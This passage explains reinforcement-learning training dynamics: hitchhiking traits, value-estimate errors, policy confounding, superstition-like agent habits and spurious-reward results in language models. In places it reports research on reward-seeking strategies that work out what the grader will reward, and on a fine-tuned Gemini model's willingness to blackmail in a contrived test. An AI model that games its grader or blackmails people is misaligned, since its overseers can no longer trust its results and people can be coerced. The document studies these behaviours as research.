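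Since the equation must hold, the 0.98 shows only that 512 sampled answers per update were enough to estimate the covariance well in a real language model. The link between initial correlation and later direction could have failed, so it is a finding about training. It is a weaker result, however, because it rests on ten features chosen for their extreme correlations and gives little indication of how far each would move.

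In a companion experiment that trained all the layers, Soubki and colleagues separated selection from transmission over the first three updates. In the first run, selection lowered all five controls, even though these features had no correlation with correctness at the start. The declines were small compared with those of the negatively correlated features, but the second run gave nearly the same figures for several of the controls. Drift would not repeat itself so closely, so some steady pressure must have acted on the controls.

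Answer length is one possible cause. The grader checks the last answer in the text, so it marks a model wrong for finishing a problem and then making up another. Early training may have taught the model to stop after finishing the problem. Each feature's score was its highest value anywhere in the answer, so shorter answers would tend to lower many features' scores at once, whatever those features represent.

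Transmission effects were also large in the companion experiment. Transmission was on average about 55% as large as the total change for the five positively correlated features, and about 2% as large for the five negatively correlated ones. One feature behaved like the sign-off detector in the example above. In the first run, selection raised it by about 0.10 over three updates and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, for a net fall of about 0.05. The other two runs gave similar figures.

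The first estimates of these components were unreliable because the model had changed so much in three updates that the 512 samples carried only as much information as 6 to 12 ordinary ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured the components again from fresh samples, and they still had opposite signs in all three runs. A developer who tracked only the feature's average level would have seen it fall and missed that training was selecting for the outputs that showed the feature most.

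Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for any that become more common. A penalty large enough to outweigh the trait's correlation with success should work, but developers must first know which trait to measure.

### Why varied training may favour general traits

The Price equation takes the growth of each output as given. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to explain that growth. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research presents such measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments on the subject, and reports testing the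 framework on several models and training set-ups.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One of these strategies is to seek reward for its own sake by working out what the grader will reward.

Training in varied environments could favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update in which a strategy earns reward multiplies its odds by 1.01. If all the updates come from one environment, the odds of a trick specific to that environment and of a general strategy both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the updates are split equally among ten environments, each specific trick earns reward in only 100 of them and its odds grow 2.7-fold, while the general strategy's odds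 still grow 21,000-fold. The general strategy could start out a thousand times rarer than each trick and end up nearly eight times as common.

This assumes that a rare strategy grows at the same rate as a common one, which is true of natural policy gradient with exact updates. Under an ordinary softmax policy gradient, a rare strategy grows more slowly, and a model may never sample a very rare one. The same effect would then require more variety, or variety might not be enough.

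*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model of the same question, reached a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot of training diversity against the reasoning's starting probability, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line, so the diversity required roughly follows a power law in that probability.

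*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also includes the starting probability, but in words instead of equations. According to this model, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes it to be selected, and patterns that were likely to begin with have an advantage. The first of these principles describes strategies such as copying hints, but it must be extended to cover hitchhiking traits, which spread without causing their own selection.

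Evidence from real language models is still thin and partly conflicting. In one experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat that experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of an odd trait spreading through a commercial model. Beginning with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score dropped and no training measurement jumped. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when the company investigated, a safety researcher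 who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check.

The pattern became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. The instructions probably account for part of that difference.

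OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. In Price equation terms, this audit estimated the relationship between the trait and reward, which usually produces a covariance between the trait and growth.

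Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The smallest number of datasets that can give a figure of 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the reward signal had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would be positive only about once in 75 tries. The evidence against chance is a little weaker than that, because OpenAI picked this signal out for looking unusual. But the habit also grew over several generations of models, and sampling error would be unlikely to keep having the same effect.

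It is harder to tell whether the goblins were rewarded directly or only accompanied something that was. OpenAI writes in its summary that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which would make the goblins a direct response to a badly aimed reward. In its step-by-step account, however, the reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples happen to contain the verbal tic. That would make the goblins a hitchhiking trait, like the sign-offs in the four-output example.

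The audit fits both accounts because it compared different answers to the same task, and an answer with a goblin may also have been funnier or livelier than one without. A sharper test would take a single answer, replace "little goblin" with "little problem", and score both versions. If the creature version scored higher, the word itself was being rewarded, but if the scores matched, the word had only accompanied a rewarded style. OpenAI reports no test of this kind.

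Mentions of goblins also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. If so, the selection term for ordinary prompts would be positive even though no reward on those prompts favoured the trait. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

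Creature words could also spread without reward, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. Developers often use a model's own outputs as those texts, so once creature words were common in the outputs, the next model could learn them and produce more of them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

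The evidence suggests that a reward favoured these outputs for one reason or the other, and that they then spread through transfer and imitation. Chance may still have influenced which creatures became most common. But a model that already linked nerdy talk with fantasy would be likely to mention goblins, and the range of other animals suggests a broad tendency more than one word that was rewarded by chance.

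OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the rise in goblin mentions in that model is not evidence against the filtering. For the same reason, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress those mentions.

Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits of a Gemini model trained only by fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For these two traits, they found small sets of prompts they could drop from the data without removing the behaviour. When they kept the same prompts but had a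 different model write the answers, the behaviour went away.

Engels and Nanda don't yet know what in the filtered data carries such traits. One of their hypotheses is that the filter misses mild versions, and another is that a model can pick up traits from a closely related model's text even when the text is unrelated to them. A verbal tic may be easier to filter than a disposition to blackmail, because a word search can find it. But if mentioning goblins is part of a broader playful style, deleting those answers could leave much of that style in the data. Having a model without the habit rewrite the answers might work better.

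## Value errors and habits that limit an agent's own experience

An agent uses its value estimates to choose actions, and those actions determine which experience it learns from. A chance error in an estimate can therefore prevent the agent from getting the experience that would correct the error.

### Following one lucky win backwards

Value-based agents, and the critics in methods such as PPO, usually learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Earlier methods compared a prediction with the final outcome. The method that Sutton (1988) introduced in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* compares it with the next prediction:

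$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

V(s) is the estimated return from position s, s′ is the next position, r is the reward received between them, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The difference δ is the TD error.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a driver going home who, on reaching the car, expects the trip to take another 35 minutes. The highway drive goes well, but a slow truck then delays the driver, and the trip from the car takes 38 minutes. A method that waits for the final result raises the estimate made at the car, although the truck was probably bad luck. TD learning lowers that estimate, because the driver left the highway after 15 minutes and expected another 15, for a total of 30. The delay behind the truck changes only the estimates made from the highway exit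 onwards.

Suppose that every game of the chess program passes through the same five positions before it ends. The program wins 60% of the time, and its estimates for all five are correct at 0.6. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1, one lucky win changes them as follows:

| Position | Without traces | With traces (λ = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth (last) | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Fourth | 0.600 | 0.636 |
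| Third | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| Second | 0.600 | 0.629 |
| First | 0.600 | 0.626 |

Without traces, only the last estimate moves, because each earlier one still matches the next. In the next game, the fourth estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the inflated 0.64, to 0.604, whatever the result. The error passed back to the fourth position can also outlast the fifth position's error. On average, the fifth position's error shrinks by 10% per game, while the fourth's grows to a peak of about 0.016 after nine or ten games. From then on, the fourth position is more overrated than the fifth.

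Eligibility traces spread credit to earlier positions immediately. The trace for a position rises by 1 when the program reaches it, then is multiplied by γλ with every move, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes every estimate in proportion to its trace. Only the latest position's estimate changes if λ = 0, but with λ = 1 and no discounting, all five estimates would rise by 0.04, much as REINFORCE credits all fifty moves of a game equally.

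Sutton and Barto show the same contrast for an agent that wanders through a grid until it finds a reward. One-step learning raises the value of only the last action, while traces raise the value of every action on the path, including detours, by amounts that shrink towards the start. Long traces give deserved credit sooner but also add more noise. Sutton and Barto say that this fading credit is often the best choice, and intermediate values of λ did best in their tests.

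This luck can cause lasting errors only if the agent acts on its estimates. If the policy never changes, one-step TD learning with a table of separate estimates provably reaches the true values, as long as the learning rate shrinks suitably over time.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning moves each action value Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Using the maximum means assuming the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. The highest averages about 0.6 with two actions and about 2.5 with a hundred. This upward bias shrinks with experience. If each of the ten estimates averaged 25 such results instead of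 one, the highest would average about 0.3.

Under a fixed policy, overestimates from good luck and underestimates from bad luck both pass back to earlier estimates, where they tend to cancel, but taking the maximum passes back mostly the overestimates. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which overestimates spread to the estimates before them and cause more overestimation.

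Inflated value estimates do harm when the inflation is uneven, since raising every estimate by the same amount would not change which action looks best. Uneven inflation favours situations with many options and noisy rewards. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent can go right and finish with 0, or go left to a position with many actions. Each of those actions gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is always a mistake, but at least one of the many actions has usually looked good by luck. Over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first went left much more often than right. Even in the long run, it went left about 5% more often than was optimal.

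Van Hasselt proposed the standard remedy in 2010, in *Double Q-learning*. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and flips a coin at each step to decide which to update. When it updates Q₁, it lets Q₁ pick the next action and takes that action's value from Q₂:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s', a')\big)$$

Luck that makes an action look good in one set doesn't affect its estimate in the other, so the apparent value in the ten-action example falls from 1.5 to 0 on average. In the left-or-right example, the method removed essentially all the harm.

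The double method can instead underestimate the value of the best action, because the action it picks may not be the best one. If one action is truly worth 0.5 and another 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1, ordinary Q-learning would estimate the best action's value at about 0.85 on average, and the double method would estimate it at about 0.32.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which applied Q-learning to Atari video games in 2015, also overestimates action values. Double DQN followed in 2016, but it trains only one network and uses an older copy of that network for the second set of estimates, so the two sets share some errors. Nagarajan and colleagues went back to training two value functions that learn from each other. Across 57 Atari games, their method reduced overestimation and performed better overall than Double DQN.

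### Overrated actions get tested and underrated ones do not

When an agent overestimates the value of an action, it takes that action and gets results that correct the estimate, as the chess program does when it overrates the pawn push. But if a few unlucky losses make the program underrate the knight retreat, it stops playing the retreat, so the estimate stays too low.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that ordinary learning from success can produce the apparent aversion to risk and change often seen in people and organisations, which is usually attributed to character or culture.

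In a small example, an action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal odds, and a safe alternative always gives 0, so both are worth 0 on average. An agent repeats the action as long as its average reward is not negative. Half of all agents get −1 on the first try and never return, so their estimate stays at −1. The others continue, but about 92% of all agents have quit within 100 tries. With unlimited tries, every agent eventually quits, and the final estimates average about −0.57 instead of 0.

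Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner only tries the worse-looking option less often instead of giving it up completely. Most Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, also underestimate an option's value.

Random exploration helps, but slowly. Suppose the chess program picks one of ten moves at random in 10% of games and plays the move it rates highest in the rest. It tries the underrated retreat in about one game in a hundred. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the error in the retreat's estimated value takes about seven tries, or roughly 700 games.

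The asymmetry affects which superstitious habits can last in a value-based agent. Repetition brings the estimate for the pawn push back to the true 60%. But if bad luck has left the estimate for the retreat too low, at 55%, the program keeps pushing the pawn. The error is in the estimate for the retreat, so checking only the estimate for the push would not reveal it. Policy-gradient methods can get stuck in a similar way when they commit to one option before sampling the others enough.

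### Routines that create false correlations

A settled routine can mislead an agent even when its estimates are correct for every situation it visits. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding, a false correlation between observations and reward that exists only because the agent follows a narrow routine.

One of their test worlds is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal earns +1 and the wrong one −1, with a small penalty for each step. The agent can remember what it saw.

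An agent that wanders at random must remember the signal all the way. But with practice it may settle on one route for each colour, taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then tell from its location what the signal was, so it can ignore the signal after the first move and still earn full reward.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. After slipping, an agent that relies on its location heads for the wrong goal. It could have switched paths in the original maze too, but it had stopped doing so.

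The formal definition compares observing with intervening. Let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the agent still takes into account, such as its location. A policy π confounds this simplified view if, for some situation and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of the next situation. The left side is the reward when the agent's own routine has brought it there. On the right, "do" means that something else put it there. At the green goal, the left side is always +1, while the right side can be +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

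This differs from superstitious reinforcement because it does not require luck or credit for a useless action. It also differs from the pawn push that spread alongside early development, because here the agent creates the correlation itself. More data cannot reveal the mistake if all of it comes from the same routine.

The experiments fit this account. Suau and colleagues compared DQN with PPO, which learns only from games played by its current policy. PPO's results in the icy maze rose, then fell once the agent committed to its routes. DQN also learns from a store of older experience, and it continued to solve both versions long after it had settled on a routine. When the store held the latest 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN's performance on the ice declined too.

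Random actions can replace some of the missing variety. DQN with the small store could still cope with the ice if it kept exploring 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but similar noise was not enough in another test world.

Older data corrects value errors less reliably when it comes from a different agent. In the 2025 paper *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a learner with a restricted view of an Atari game trained on the play of a demonstrator that could see everything. Because the learner could not see where the opponent had been standing, it overestimated how effective shots to the centre were, and the demonstrations made its learning worse.

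Designers can also build misleading cues into a task by accident. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pole-balancing experiment in which the agent receives four real measurements and eight that only correlate with success. Its remedy is to hide the eight from the policy, but this requires the developer to know in advance which measurements matter. That knowledge would not help in the T-Maze, where the agent needs its location to solve the task.

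### What the advantage function changes

Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that advantages offer protection, and that PPO, which uses them, failed in the T-Maze because a common programming choice had cancelled their benefit.

The argument uses a corridor task called Key2Door, in which the agent has to collect a key near one end and open a door at the other. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step gives a small negative reward. The agent can see its location and whether it has the key. Once it has learned the task, it always has the key when it is next to the door, so it may learn to move right from that position whether or not it has the key. In the test version, it starts next to the door without the key.

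The advantage is the return minus the average value of all situations that look the same to the agent. Suau shows that this equals

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

P is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among all those that look the same, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The more routine a combination is, the smaller its advantage becomes. For an agent that considers only its location, the figures for moving right next to the door are:

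| How often the agent takes the best action | With the key: return | With the key: advantage | Without the key: return | Without the key: advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

If the update uses raw returns, every routine success strengthens moving right by the full amount, while the rare failed attempt without the key has no effect. If the update uses advantages instead, routine successes have almost no effect and the rare failure has a large one.

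Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, so this benefit arises only because training uses limited batches. Nearly every batch from a competent agent contains only successes with the key. Training on the raw returns from these batches makes the agent more likely to repeat its routine, so the informative failures become even rarer.

Suau tested PPO and REINFORCE in Key2Door, the T-Maze and a third small world, with ten runs each. Agents trained on raw returns did poorly once they were forced off their usual path, while agents trained on advantages did well both on and off it. The advantage-trained agents' choices continued to depend on the key, and in the T-Maze they kept using a variety of routes.

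Most PPO programs, however, rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which enlarges them again when nearly all of them are tiny. With rescaling, the agents failed the Key2Door test, which supports Suau's explanation for PPO's poor results in 2023. GRPO similarly divides by the spread of a group's rewards, but these experiments did not include it.

Larger batches helped agents trained on raw returns in two of the three worlds but made little difference in the T-Maze. Suau draws no conclusions about complex tasks because all three worlds were designed to expose the problem. The formula also assumes that returns come at least partly from actual play. If a network with the same blind spot estimated all the returns, the formula would not hold as it stands.

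### The agents that waited in the corner

The best-known comparison between a game-playing agent and Skinner's pigeons predates this theory. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on four games with misleading rewards. In one, Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can then give points to three bankers, who disappear and later return with a larger sum.

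| Banker | Points paid in | Points returned | Delay in game ticks | Profit per 30 ticks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 1.7 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random starts, using advantage actor-critic (A2C). All five learned the same odd routine. They collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When the banker returned, they ran back, invested again and went back to the corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one.

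Waiting in the corner did not cause the payment, and the agents could have reinvested sooner if they had stood next to the banker. They averaged about 70 points. The best of six planning programs, which could simulate future play, averaged 190, but the other five scored below 18.

The untrained agents had reached all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss of points, giving up first the blue banker, then the red and finally the green. They later went back to using only the green one. This resembles the hot stove effect, since the agents stopped investing before they had linked the loss to the later reward, and then had little experience from which to learn the link.

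In another of the games, flowers grow in value up to ten points if left alone. As the agent became faster at collecting them, it picked them before they had grown, and its score fell. It also came across fewer fully grown flowers, from which it could have learned the benefit of waiting.

Bontrager and colleagues called the corner routine a superstition. They assumed that an agent had wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the payment arrived, and then had little reason to change. They were excited that Skinner had reported similar behaviour in pigeons.

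Chance alone explains the results poorly. Accidents should have left different agents waiting in different parts of the board, perhaps including some beside the banker, but all five waited at the far right. If the walk takes about as long as the payment, the return trip also roughly doubles the time between investments. Neutral drift could not easily maintain a habit that repeatedly loses so much time.

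Bontrager and colleagues offer a better explanation in the same paper. They noticed that walking to the far corner took as long as the green banker's payment took to arrive. A2C used actual rewards from only five steps at a time and relied on its critic beyond that, so credit for a payment 30 ticks later had to pass back through many intermediate estimates. If the agent stood still, the screen would probably look much the same throughout the wait, and the critic could not estimate how close the payment was. During the walk, each position corresponds to a different time since the investment, so the critic can learn that the payment is getting closer and pass some of its value back to the decision to invest.

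This fits policy confounding well. In Invest, the corner predicts payment only because the agent goes there straight after investing, so its location indicates the time. Suau and colleagues describe the reverse case in a maze with a visible clock, where an agent that always takes the same route can use the time to tell where it is. The walk to the corner does not produce the payment, but it may have allowed the agent to learn to invest at all. Chance probably still decided between the top and bottom corners.

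The agents formed the habit even though A2C uses advantages. This does not contradict Suau's later result, because A2C's estimates here depended heavily on a critic that had no direct access to the time, and the habit may have been the agents' only way of measuring it.

Both explanations rest on recordings of play, and Bontrager and colleagues ran no experiment to separate them. One test would be to show a countdown on the screen during training. If the corner served as a clock, agents trained with the countdown should wait beside the banker instead, whereas an accidental habit should appear about as often as before. Another test would be to place a trained agent in the corner when it has not invested and read the critic's estimate. A high value would show that the critic had wrongly linked the corner with payment. Changing the delay would also help. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that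 the agents might have learned to use the slower bankers on a larger board, where they could have found a spot far enough away to match the longer wait.

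## Training language models on random or faulty rewards

Rewarding a language model's answers by coin flip is the closest machine counterpart to feeding a pigeon on a timer. Giving every answer the same reward would teach the model nothing in GRPO, because identical rewards within a group cancel out. Coin flips instead reinforce some answers in each group and discourage others at random. Since no behaviour affects the reward, training should produce only neutral drift.

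Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, instead reported a large improvement. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba that specialises in mathematics, with 16 answers per problem. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They then compared five rewards over 300 training steps:

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
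| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Matching a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | A 50% chance, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A reward probability of zero left the model unchanged, as expected.

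Much of the improvement came as the model switched from plain language to code. The untrained model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of its plain-language answers. Training with coin-flip rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. After 150 steps, the model had switched from plain language to code on 142 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on these had risen from 24% to 69%. These problems accounted for 64 of its 78 additional correct answers.

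Shao and colleagues also tested whether code contributed to the improvement. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The format reward stopped helping when answers also had to avoid Python. The wrong-label reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. Less repetition may also have helped, because a reward for avoiding repeated text improved the model too.

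The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. Most of them never wrote code for these problems. One OLMo 2 version wrote code 98% of the time, but writing more would not have helped it, because only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language.

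### How clipping can give noise a direction

When a coin flip decides the reward, gains and losses should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping, GRPO's cap on the size of each update, keeps them from cancelling.

GRPO generates a large batch of answers and then makes several updates from it, eight in their main experiments. After the first update, the policy π differs from the policy π_old that wrote the answers. GRPO measures the difference for each token as a ratio ρ and maximises a clipped objective:

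$$\rho=\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})},\qquad \min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

A is the advantage and ε is 0.2, so the clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2. Under random rewards, this has three consequences:

- While a token's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages cancel on average.
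- Above 1.2, positive advantages have no further effect but negative ones still do, so the average push is downwards.
- Below 0.8, negative advantages have no further effect but positive ones still do, so the average push is upwards.

Clipping pushes a token back once its probability has moved too far within a batch, but the limits are proportional to the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping never pushes it down. If a token starts at 2%, clipping pushes it down as soon as it passes 2.4%.

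The rare token also gets an upward push if it falls below 1.6%, so the net effect isn't obvious. It is easiest to see with only two tokens, at 85% and 15%. The limits for the rarer one are 12% and 18%, which are 0.26 and 0.22 away from its starting point in log-odds. Random movement therefore reaches the upper limit sooner, and the push back is also stronger there, so the common token gains on average. If both tokens start at 50%, the limits are symmetrical and neither gains on average.

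Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found this bias in a task that didn't involve language, in which a program chose between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO favoured whichever option the program was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, which has no clipping, did not.

This account fits the difference between model families. Clipping would strengthen common habits in any model, and Qwen2.5-Math happened to have a common habit that was correlated with correct answers.

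To test the account, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers produced only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. Accuracy then stayed fairly steady. The third deleted the clipping term and kept all eight updates. Results then varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. On average, none of the three methods improved the model, whereas standard training with clipping consistently did.

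The wide variation looks like neutral drift. Deleting the term left many noisy updates with no limit on their size, while the other two methods made only an eighth as many updates.

### Remembered problems and low starting scores

One objection is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

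Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They concluded that clipping on MATH-500 had helped the model retrieve memorised answers, which already had high probabilities.

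The evidence of memorisation is convincing, but the arithmetic test doesn't isolate memorisation as the cause. The new problems also required long calculations with high-precision decimal answers, so the model's existing habits may have been less useful. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in competition problems. Coin-flip rewards raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest, by 10.2 points, but gains from spurious rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's release. They suggested that the newer problems were further from what the model knew.

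*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for memorised answers and identifies layers that it associates with a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that memory caused the improvement, so the study is better evidence of where the change happens than of whether contamination caused it.

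Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object instead that the starting scores were too low. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before this training than official or standardised evaluations did. If training mainly teaches a model to cope with the test's format, a better prompt or a better way of extracting answers could do the same.

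Results in the original paper strongly support this objection. With four other prompts, the untrained model scored between 55.8% and 68.8%. The highest score, from a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin, was only two points below the 70.8% the model reached after training on coin flips. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent gain disappeared when they tested the untrained model without its chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a question.

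Format can't explain the whole gain, because the model also wrote more code and solved more problems with it. But the 21-point gain is a poor measure of how much new ability the random rewards produced. Shao and colleagues state in their revised abstract that such gains need not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Is clipping really the cause?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got different results. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping made the model's outputs more predictable, and removing it made them more varied, but accuracy could improve in either case.

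They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or four tokens in an answer of 4,096, and at most 0.2%. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping could not provide a useful learning signal.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. The ordinary part is random and averages to zero, while the effect of clipping may have a consistent direction. A consistent effect 17 times smaller than the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 300 updates, since 17² is 289. The inconsistent results are a more serious problem for the clipping account than the size of the effect.

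Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so coin-flip rewards go to fewer mistakes. If n of G answers are correct, their formula for the credit that correct answers are expected to lose is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also the total credit that correct answers would get from a perfect grader, so they are left with zero credit on average, however strong the model is. Their argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they improve.

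Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, but whether it rose or fell depended on the random seed. These results support the idea that the shortcuts in PPO and GRPO affect performance, but not that they reliably improve it.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the best evidence on the role of the starting model. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. Both versions then trained on the same stored answers with the same coin flips. The figures are averages over 16 runs:

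| Who wrote the answers | Earlier version's gain (points) | Later version's gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Both versions trained on the same lucky mistakes, so the number of mistakes cannot explain the difference. Memorised answers can't fully explain the gains either, because the test problems were newly generated arithmetic questions.

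In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths problems used in training with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, some of the 32 runs improved greatly, and the best went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Apparently, random updates can strengthen useful habits only if the prompt leads the model to use them. This fits the conclusion of *Mirage or Method?* (2025) that such surprising results depend on whether the model could already solve the task within several attempts.

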